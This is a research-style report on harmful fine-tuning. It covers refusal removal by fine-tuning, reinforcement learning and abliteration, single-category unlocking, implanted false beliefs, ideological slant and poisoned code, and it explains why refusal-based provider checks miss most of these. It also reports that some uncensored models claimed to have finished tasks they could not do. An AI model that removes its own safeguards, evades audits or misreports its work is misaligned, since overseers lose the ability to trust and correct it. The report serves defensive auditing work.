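# How visible different harmful fine-tuning objectives are to refusal-based safety checks

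## Five ways fine-tuning can make a model harmful

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a small dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a company's customer-service transcripts or legal questions with good answers. The existing model, called the parent model, has already learned language and most of its knowledge from a much larger body of text. The fine-tuning dataset can be tiny. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on between 50 and 200 examples at a time.

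Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at their task, and they succeed. The same procedure can also make a model harmful in several different ways, and a safety check that catches one may miss another.

Much fine-tuning leaves the parent model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The usual form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B (m by r) and A (r by n), where r is small. The fine-tuned model then uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor, in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training so few numbers makes LoRA attractive to firms that fine-tune for many customers at once, according to Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses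 for Large Language Models*. An add-on published as its own file is a complete record of what the training changed, but once somebody merges it into W, a checker needs a copy of the parent to recover the change.

### Safety training and refusal

Before release, developers usually give a model safety training, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. A refusal is an answer that declines the task, typically with a phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Since safety training is itself largely fine-tuning, later fine-tuning can, unsurprisingly, undo it.

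Training of this kind teaches a model to decide whether to refuse based on the request. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that this decision can depend on wording. The company's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, then refused a slightly more sinister-sounding version that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, they changed the training to grade the answer instead. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a general answer to a borderline question, without operational details, can still get a high one. This makes the line between complying and refusing less sharp, though the model should still refuse a plainly malicious request.

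### Who has to judge a fine-tuned model

In the provider setting, as Huang and colleagues describe it, a firm safety-trains a model and then fine-tunes it on its own machines, using data a customer uploads. The finished model answers the customer from the firm's servers. The customer chooses the data but doesn't control the training. Some customers upload harmful examples on purpose, but more often, according to Huang and colleagues, they have collected such examples without noticing.

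*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) defines the problem that a fine-tuning provider faces. The checker has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and assumes that the original model is harmless. The checker must decide before deployment whether fine-tuning has made the model dangerous, without flagging legitimate customers.

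According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning of models with public weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that launched with 14 such models and has since added more than 20. Tinker's customers write their own training loop and send calls to the company's hardware, so a checker would presumably have to reconstruct the dataset from those calls.

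Someone who downloads a finished model has far less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as "open-weight" when anyone can freely download its weights, and anyone can then modify it without the original developer's oversight. Most of these downloads come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the records of 1,922,385 models there in August 2025. Only 29.6% of the records named a base model, meaning the model it was built from, and 7.1% named any training dataset.

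*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build them into software. Both groups had trouble tracing where a model came from when its base model was undocumented, yet about half of the publishers and only a quarter of the users rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model. The file a person downloads may also be a repackaged copy of an already modified model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 original models with their safety behaviour deliberately removed and 8,164 versions compressed to run on home computers, mostly by people other than the original makers.

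### The five objectives

Wholesale refusal removal makes a model comply with nearly every kind of harmful request. On Hugging Face this is called "uncensoring", a term that 10a Labs applies both to retraining and to methods that alter a model's internals without training. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to estimate the worst that others could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls the result an anti-refusal version. In an example from Egler and colleagues, a user asks for a phishing email to steal people's passwords. The original model replies that it cannot help, while the fine-tuned model replies "Sure!" and supplies the email. 10a Labs found thousands of uncensored models, partly by searching for telltale words, because people who publish such models tend to advertise the fact. Someone who publishes a model with a planted falsehood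 has no comparable reason to label it.

Single-category unlocking is fine-tuning meant to make a model comply with harmful requests in one hazard category while still refusing them in the others. Suppose someone trains a model only on requests that violate privacy. When a user asks for help working out where a former partner now lives and when she is at home, the parent model refuses and the fine-tuned model complies. If the same user asks for help with a weapon, the fine-tuned model is still supposed to refuse. The outcome may differ from this aim, so *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) includes experiments that train models on a single harm category and test them on the rest.

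An implanted belief is a false claim that someone has trained or edited into a model so that its answers treat the claim as fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A user who asks for a web page with a cake recipe gets a competent page with the wrong oven temperature. A wrong drug dose implanted the same way could do far more damage.

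There are two main ways to give a model such a belief. Knowledge editing changes a stored fact directly in the weights, for example by replacing 350 with 450 as the best temperature for baking cakes. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all set in a world where the claim is true, and the target model is then fine-tuned on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

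Ideological slant is a systematic lean in a model's answers on political or value questions, and it can come from data that looks respectable. Graham and colleagues had 200 economics questions answered in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions, all in dry academic prose that passes content moderation, and fine-tuned a separate model on each version. When asked "What do you think about Black people?", the model trained on right-leaning answers replied that remaining disparities came mainly from "acquired skills and preferences" and less from continuing discrimination, although its training data covered only economics. The slant need not be intentional, since some of the datasets in the same study imitate ordinary commercial material, such as workplace guidance from a human-resources consultant.

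Vulnerable code does what the user asked for but contains a security flaw that an attacker can exploit. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) studies models tampered with to produce three such flaws from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One is cross-site scripting, which could arise when a developer asks for a Python function that shows each commenter's name beneath a post. The parent model passes the name through a template function that neutralises any code in it, while the fine-tuned model pastes the name straight into the page. Both versions work when the developer tries them, but the pasted version lets a stranger enter a script as his name and have it run in the browser of everyone who reads the comments.

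The requests for the cake recipe, the opinion and the comment function are not harmful. The parent and the fine-tuned model both answer them, so their refusal counts are the same. A refusal test is a fixed set of harmful requests scored by how often the model declines or complies, so it includes no requests like these. A safety check that relies mainly on such tests (a refusal-based check) therefore does not directly measure a model's beliefs, the slant of its answers or the code it writes.

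Fine-tuning that does not target refusals may still affect them indirectly. Training a model for one purpose often changes its other behavior, and these unintended changes are called collateral shifts. For example, a model trained to write vulnerable code might also refuse less. A refusal test can detect a collateral shift that affects refusals, but this relies on an accidental side effect of training, and the test shows that something has changed without showing what.

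### What "visible" means

A harmful objective is visible if a checker can measure a difference between the fine-tuned model and a suitable reference before the model harms anyone. Discovering vulnerable code only after a website is hacked doesn't count, because the check has already failed by then.

The natural reference for a fine-tuned model is its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. Let s be any score, such as a refusal rate, a benchmark result or a rating of political lean, averaged over repeated answers because a model's output varies from run to run. The checker needs the difference s(fine-tuned) − s(parent). The fine-tuned model's score alone is not enough, because a model that leans left on a questionnaire may have inherited that lean from its parent.

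Even this difference mixes two effects. Any further training moves a model somewhat, whatever the data, and Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which safety declined after fine-tuning on entirely benign examples. To separate the effects, a checker can make a matched control, a second fine-tune of the same parent with the same setup and harmless content. The difference then splits in two:

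s(fine-tuned) − s(parent) = [s(control) − s(parent)] + [s(fine-tuned) − s(control)]

The first bracket is the effect of training itself, and the second is the effect of the harmful content. Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers serve as a control of this kind, because the questions, length and prose style stay the same while the lean is removed.

A good control is sometimes harder to construct. Egler and colleagues include among their harmless models one trained on insecure code presented as educational material. Comparing it with a model trained on insecure code without that framing isolates the effect of the framing, but not the effect of the security flaws, because both datasets contain them. Isolating the effect of the flaws would require a control trained on secure code written for the same requests.

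### What a checker may have to work with

The literature on auditing sorts evidence by the access it requires, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) use mostly the same terms. With black-box access, a checker can question a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. *Frontier AI Auditing* places a gray-box level between the two, covering partial information such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels and covers the training data, documentation, code and logs.

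This scheme does not list the parent model separately, although visibility is defined by a difference that can't be computed without it. Listing it separately gives four kinds of evidence, which are very unevenly available in the two settings.

| Evidence | What it allows | Provider | Person who downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Asking questions and scoring the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Parent model | Asking both models the same questions; training a matched control | Yes | Only if the publisher names it and it is public |
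| Weights and activations | Examining the model's internals, and comparing them with the parent's | Yes | Yes, but the comparison needs the parent |
| Training data | Reading what the model was trained on | Yes, where customers upload it | Rarely |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat access as one of three resources an auditor needs, alongside the number of queries the auditor may make and the size of the detector the auditor can train. Their framework varies all three together and looks for combinations that perform equally well. Where it finds them, an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. That possibility matters most to people who download models, since they can query a model as often as their hardware allows but usually have no dataset to read.

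More queries may never reveal a trained behaviour that depends on a trigger, a feature of the prompt without which the behaviour does not appear. A provider can search the training data for signs of a trigger. Someone with only the downloaded model has complete white-box access, which is more than outside auditors of closed commercial models usually get, but often has neither the training data nor the original model for comparison.

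## How a refusal test works and why it catches wholesale refusal removal

A refusal test counts a model's answers to requests that its parent declined. Wholesale refusal removal is the easiest of the five objectives to see because it produces such answers. The verdict still depends on which requests the tester sends, how the tester scores the replies and what score counts as too high, and any of these choices can make it wrong.

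### From a list of requests to a rate

The tester first picks a list of requests, and five lists are common in work on fine-tuning. AdvBench is a plain collection of harmful instructions. HEx-PHI sorts its requests by type, including malware, hate speech and privacy violations. HarmBench covers copyright as well as crime, so the test prompts that *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) took from it include both a request for the lyrics of a Coldplay song and requests for help with cybercrime. StrongREJECT comes with its own scoring method, which other researchers apply to other lists. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 risk categories that range from terrorism to unqualified medical advice. Because the lists differ so much, a model's compliance rate on one is a poor guide to its rate on another.

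The tester sends each request to the model and records the reply. The model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely piece, so its replies barely vary. At 0.7 it may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that did this when asked for abuse aimed at Asian students. It scolded the user in one reply and wrote the abuse in another. Benchmark designers have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0.

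The way to score a reply with the least compute is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". A judge model needs more compute but takes the whole reply into account. SORRY-Bench supplies one, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled replies. Its agreement with human labellers, corrected for chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels each reply safe or unsafe, while some other judges give a grade. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes StrongREJECT's classifier as giving a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when the model is willing to help and also provides specific, relevant information.

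Suppose the tester sends N requests and writes xᵢ = 1 if the model complied with request i and xᵢ = 0 if it did not. The compliance rate is

r = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If the requests are a random sample of the harmful requests people might make, the standard error of the rate is

SE(r) = √( r(1 − r) / N )

SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, so a rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Each category has only ten requests, which raises the standard error to 16 points, so a single category's result is weak evidence.

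Sending every request k times helps only in part. If pᵢ is the model's chance of complying with request i, the variance of the rate is

Var(pᵢ) / N + [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (N·k)

Repeats shrink the second term. Only a longer list shrinks the first.

The last step is to compare the refusal rate with a threshold. If the checker has the parent model, the threshold can apply to the difference between the two models' rates, whose standard error is roughly √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. Without the parent, the threshold has to apply to the fine-tuned model's rate alone, even though parents' refusal rates differ widely. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that refused more than 90% of AdvBench requests before any tampering, and excluded a seventh, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because it refused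 only 16% to 18% as released. A fixed threshold that suits the six would flag even harmless fine-tunes of Mistral.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

Companies that fine-tune models for customers usually combine several defences. Egler and colleagues list filtering the uploaded data, evaluating the finished model, and moderating its use. Refusal-style tests are part of the evaluation step.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, as it stood in June 2026, sets out a check that the company runs when a fine-tuning job finishes. It assesses the model in 13 categories:

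- advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- threatening harassment
- hate, and separately hate with threats
- sensitive data, and separately highly sensitive data
- instructions for illicit acts
- propaganda, meaning praise or assistance for an ideology that violates OpenAI's policies
- instructions for self-harm, and separately expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
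- violence

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

A rule that blocks a model for failing any one of 13 categories needs lenient thresholds or large samples to avoid blocking harmless models. If each category wrongly failed 1% of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the rule would block about 12% of them (1 − 0.99¹³). OpenAI has not published how often its check wrongly blocks models, but at least one customer has reported a similar problem. In a thread on the company's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user of GPT-4.1 mini wrote that a dataset that had passed earlier now failed with the same seed and parameters. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a verdict can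 change when the customer has changed nothing.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (November 2025 version) describes two checks. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if any of it exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same kinds of content in its replies. If the model produces them at more than an acceptable rate, it cannot be deployed. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes how its general testing tools work. One GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts, and a second labels the replies from very low to high risk.

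So OpenAI and Microsoft measure something slightly different from refusal. They check a model's output for harmful content, and a model can pass without ever refusing outright. OpenAI's category for illicit acts would cover a phishing email that an uncensored model writes on request, but none of Microsoft's four categories clearly would. Neither list covers insecure code or false factual claims, and OpenAI's propaganda category concerns forbidden ideologies, which are very different from a rightward lean on tax policy.

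Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same harmless data that had made two open models more compliant, but the fine-tuned model scored lower for harmfulness on SORRY-Bench than the original GPT-4o mini. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training. During testing, OpenAI also emailed them a warning for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's requests ask for it. They finished the experiment with 430 requests.

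These checks apply to a shrinking group of models as OpenAI winds down its fine-tuning service. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Microsoft will keep running its customers' fine-tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027, according to its Foundry blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

### Where the scoring goes wrong

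A reply that doesn't refuse a harmful request is not necessarily harmful. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests with both a search for refusal phrases and Llama Guard 3, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 of them, or about 11%. In 92% of the disagreements, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. A tester who relied on the phrase search alone would have counted these nearly 8,900 replies as compliance.

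Many safe replies that contain no refusal phrase look like a softer sort of refusal. Lee and colleagues repeated a harmful fine-tuning run with some of the model's layers locked, to see whether that would protect it. Locking the layers raised the share of safe replies without a refusal phrase from 7% to 30% of 1,800, and two-thirds of those replies included an explicit legal or ethical warning. The phrase search found almost no refusals left in the locked models, but Llama Guard rated them less harmful than models trained without the lock on all six checkpoints.

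The opposite mistake is to score a harmless reply as fully harmful. Fraser and colleagues quote a case where a user asked for insults for a relative and the model replied with a vague remark about the economy. SORRY-Bench's judge counted this as fulfilling the request. A model can also be too broken to refuse or comply, so Lee and colleagues count a refusal only if the original model assigns its text a reasonably high probability. This rules out gibberish that happens to contain a refusal phrase.

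With a scorer like this, how much of a real change survives? Let a be the share of non-compliant replies that the scorer wrongly counts as compliance, and b the share of compliant replies that it misses. The measured rate is then

m = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a

and if a and b are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b). Take a poor scorer with a = 0.10 and b = 0.02. A parent that really complies 5% of the time measures 14%, and an uncensored model that really complies 95% of the time measures 94%. The true gap of 90 points shrinks to 79, which nobody would overlook. A true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.4, and that is already within the noise of a 440-request test. The assumption of equal error rates is also shakier for small changes, since Lee and colleagues' locked models show that training can alter how a model words its safe replies.

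The choice of scorer matters even more in small tests. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of hardening a model against harmful fine-tuning. One variant had the lowest score on OpenAI's moderation tool, while another kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. They used ten prompts and one run per variant. A 50% rate on ten prompts has a standard error of 16 points, so they rightly don't treat the difference as established.

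The formulas above also leave out variation from training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless datasets, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. Including control runs, this produced 150 saved models. In the worst case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. If the only noise came from sampling replies to the same 440 requests, five runs would typically span less than 5 points. The 9-point spread is about twice that, although it is the largest of many. Scores also varied more across five tests of one fine-tuned model than across five tests of its parent. A checker with one fine-tuned model and one test result therefore can't conclude much from a difference of a few points.

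### Three ways to remove refusals, and what each one costs

A refusal test can detect wholesale removal despite this noise because the effect is so large. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from above 90% to near zero in all six of their models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe rose from about 5% to over 94%.

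The effect does not depend on the method used to remove refusals. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Md Rysul Kabir and Zoran Tiganj removed refusals from the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a judge model rewards the ones that violate a safety policy most. Abliteration involves no training and instead edits the weights to suppress an internal feature associated with refusal. They tested the resulting models on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o mini scoring the responses from 1 to 5.

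All three routes, including abliteration, ended near the top of the scale. On AdvBench, the reinforcement-learning models scored 5.00 for both parents, and the supervised fine-tuning models scored 4.8 for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama. The three routes differed widely on general capability benchmarks. The table gives the percentage scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

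| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, parent | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, abliteration | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 |
| Llama, parent | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| Llama, abliteration | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

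Someone who ran only these benchmarks would flag the supervised models and pass the other two kinds, which comply with harmful requests just as readily. The difference is slightly less clear on other benchmarks in the study, because reinforcement learning lowered Llama's scores by a few points on some commonsense tests, including a drop from 71.7 to 65.4 on HellaSwag.

The supervised models may have collapsed partly because of how long they trained. Kabir and Tiganj explain that stopping early left compliance well below that of the reinforcement-learning models, and that training further to catch up damaged the models more. They did not match learning rates or numbers of updates between the two methods, or repeat runs with new seeds. Pandey and colleagues' results support the same explanation. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on two harmful datasets, stopping at a fixed level of training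 loss, and both resulting models scored within a point of the original's 75.7 on GSM8K. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the worse of the two lost 1.5 points out of 68. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily lower general benchmark scores much, whichever method is used.

The near-perfect harmfulness scores also depend on the test. When Kabir and Tiganj switched to a pool of HarmBench and a second set of prompts, the altered models complied with 46% to 81% of requests, while their parent models complied with 23% to 24%. Counting only replies that a further check validated as real harmful content lowered the altered models' range to 31% to 66%. Bluffing could explain part of the shortfall, since the models trained by reinforcement learning also claimed to have finished tasks they had no means of doing. The lowest compliance figure, 46% for the supervised Llama model, is still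 about twice its parent's.

A refusal test that opens with a safety reminder, or that asks a model whether a request is harmful, can pass a model that complies when a user simply makes a harmful request. When Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering, the harmfulness score of the reinforcement-learning model fell from 5.00 to 1.00 for Qwen and from 5.00 to 2.70 for Llama. These models rated harmful requests as policy violations about as reliably as their parent models did, even while complying with them. The supervised Qwen model hardly reacted to the instruction (4.8 to 4.1). Kabir and Tiganj describe supervised models in general as unresponsive, but their supervised Llama model fell from 4.9 to 2.5, a larger drop than the reinforcement-learning version of Llama showed.

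### Why a short list is enough

No list covers every harmful request, so a refusal test is useful only if its requests are representative of the ones it leaves out. There is now some evidence about why they are representative for wholesale refusal removal.

Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights a model uses to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from versions of each model whose safeguards they had bypassed, and gave every weight w a score

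I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on the harmful answer, a number that is low when the model finds that answer likely. The score estimates what would happen if they set the weight to zero. A negative value means that the loss would rise, so the weight helps to produce the answer. They then zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers even under attacks that normally get past refusals. General abilities largely survived, with the biggest loss on instruction-following.

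They next identified weights using one kind of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights found from malware answers alone also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights found from malware overlapped heavily with those found from physical harm, while weights found from harmful answers had almost no overlap with those found from trivia questions.

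If answers about malware and answers about violence depend on the same small set of weights, then a change that makes a model give one kind of harmful answer will probably make it give other kinds too, and a tester who samples a few kinds will see it. Orgad and colleagues did not test this inference. They studied the weights used to generate harmful answers, but the decision to refuse comes earlier and may work differently. Behavioural evidence fits the inference, though. When Kabir and Tiganj trained models on a single category of harm, the models also became compliant in most other categories.

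When compliance is spread evenly across harmful requests, a small test is enough to detect that a model's refusals are gone. If a parent model complies with 5% of harmful requests and an uncensored copy with 90%, testing each on ten requests gives an expected gap of 85 points, about seven times its standard error. More requests are useful mainly for measuring how bad the model is and catching narrower changes. Models whose compliance depends on a trigger are an exception, and a small test may not detect them.

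### Harmless training lowers refusal too

Since harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, a large drop in refusals does not prove that anybody intended one.

Fraser and colleagues used Dolly and Alpaca, two general question-and-answer datasets, with the safety-related questions removed. After training on 14,624 examples from either one, both open models became substantially more harmful on SORRY-Bench, and more training never brought the scores back down. The 0.73 and 0.82 from earlier belong to a Llama model fine-tuned only on Dolly. Kabir and Tiganj's deliberately uncensored models scored 0.46 to 0.81 on their pooled test. The models, requests and judges differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a checker who saw only the scores could not tell careless customers from malicious ones.

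To test whether the damage came from the data or from training itself, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less, and it fell slightly after one pass through the Dolly questions. Most of the damage therefore comes from content that is new to the model, even when that content is harmless. A matched control needs harmless data that is as new to the model as the customer's. A control trained on the parent model's own answers would barely change, and the checker would blame the customer's data for a loss of refusals that any new dataset would have caused.

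Pandey and colleagues found a much clearer separation between harmful and harmless training data. They attacked each of their fine-tuned Llama models with three automated methods for getting round refusals and measured how often the attacks succeeded. The average success rate against the original model was 18.8%. Training on general, engineering, legal or cybersecurity data raised this by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, whereas the two harmful datasets raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points. Any threshold between 3 and 23 points would have separated the two groups perfectly, but it might not separate Fraser and colleagues' models at all. The studies differ in model size, length of training and whether the tester makes plain requests or uses attacks, and any of these could account for the disagreement.

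The cause of a drop in refusals may not matter much to a provider deciding whether to deploy a model, since users can get harmful answers from an accidentally weakened model as well as from an uncensored one. The cause matters a great deal when the provider is deciding whether to ban the customer, and the provider can look for it in the uploaded dataset, as auditing agents do.

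## Unlocking a single hazard category

Testing a model on a short list of harmful requests reveals wholesale refusal removal, because the model complies with nearly all of them. If someone managed to unlock a single category, the model would still refuse almost everything on the list, and the change would be much harder to see. How much this should worry a checker depends first on whether compliance stays within that category.

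### Narrow training usually spreads

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj tested this by using reinforcement learning to train each model on only eight harmful prompts from a single category of AIR-Bench, a benchmark that draws its categories from regulations and company policies. The categories they used were criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. They trained one model per category from each of the same two parent models as before, Qwen and Llama, for twelve models in total. GPT-4o mini scored these on the same 1-to-5 scale across 16 categories of harm.

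The average score was about 4.6 out of 5. The models complied only slightly more in the category they had trained on. The main exception was training on privacy requests, which spread less to other categories, though without repeat runs it is unclear whether this difference is real. A score of 4.6 does not mean 92% compliance, since the models with wholesale refusal removal scored close to 5 and still complied on the pooled test much less often than that score suggests.

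Models trained on different categories also had activations more like one another's than like their parent model's. Microsoft (2026) found that training on even less data, a single fairly mild prompt, made OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B more permissive in every SORRY-Bench category. Both results fit the earlier evidence that different kinds of harmful answer depend on largely the same weights.

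The researchers did not try to preserve the model's other refusals in either experiment, so the results show what happens when someone trains on one category without trying to limit the side effects. The evidence is more mixed on whether someone who wanted a narrow change could get one.

### Can refusals come apart on purpose?

Models do represent different kinds of harm differently. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, built 100 pairs of closely matched prompts for each of 11 harm categories. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation, to grow cannabis in the harmful version and heirloom tomatoes in the harmless one. Subtracting the average activations on the harmless prompts from those on the harmful ones gives a vector v_c for category c. Doing the same with pairs from all the categories mixed together gives a general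 harm vector v_g. They then removed the part of v_c that overlaps with v_g:

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1. The remainder, ṽ_c, is the category residual, meaning whatever separates harmful from harmless prompts in that category beyond general harmfulness.

Park and colleagues tested the residuals by adding them to the activations of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models read harmless prompts. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to judge a harmless prompt harmful, while several others had almost no effect. The effect on refusals was less consistent. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The illegal-activity residual raised that share by only 5.1 points, but the model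 refused 7.1% of the prompts.

So refusal has some category-specific inputs, and a narrow change could in principle act on one of them. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment made the model refuse harmless prompts and involved no fine-tuning. A narrow change may also have broader effects, since adding a residual usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though the residual has no overlap with the general harm vector at the layer where the researchers add it.

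*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tests this more directly. It aims to make Qwen models answer questions about Chinese politics that they normally refuse, without making them answer harmful requests. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the activations each time the model runs. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering on 340 politically sensitive prompts and on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark.

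| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning | 92.4 | 23.8 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Next 4B, reasoning | 81.5 | 34.7 | 98 | 78 |
| Qwen3-Next 4B, standard | 89.1 | 32.7 | 99 | 55 |

The largest model lost most of its political refusals and none of the others. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while large ones represent different kinds separately. If they are right, the spread that Kabir and Tiganj saw in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters may overstate the spread in a larger one. However, the 80B result is the best of eight configurations, and the other seven left refusals of harmful requests between 81% and 92%. Political questions may also be an easy case, because a model's refusals to discuss Chinese politics have a different origin from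 its refusals to help with fraud. Two hazard categories could be harder to separate.

Edits that make a model refuse more in one category can also spread to others. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, edited under 5% of a model's weights to increase refusals in one chosen category. Their crime edit to Llama-3.1-8B raised refusals of crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts only from 1.2% to 2.6%. But it also raised refusals on HarmBench from 84.5% to 100%, and on SORRY-Bench from 75.0% to 95.2%. The edit distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well but crime from other kinds of harm poorly, even though it was meant to target only crime.

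Companies sometimes unlock a single category deliberately. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a model trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working exploit for a published vulnerability and offers a scanner instead, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber will test an exploit against a live target that the user is authorised to attack. The announcement compares the models only on security work, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5-Cyber still refuses harmful requests in other categories.

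None of these studies fine-tuned a model to comply in one hazard category while trying to preserve its refusals in the rest, with every category measured before and after. That experiment would settle whether one category can be unlocked alone. For now, there is good evidence that narrow training without an effort to preserve other refusals makes small models comply in other categories too, and some reason to think that large models can be deliberately changed in only one.

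### How one category vanishes into an average

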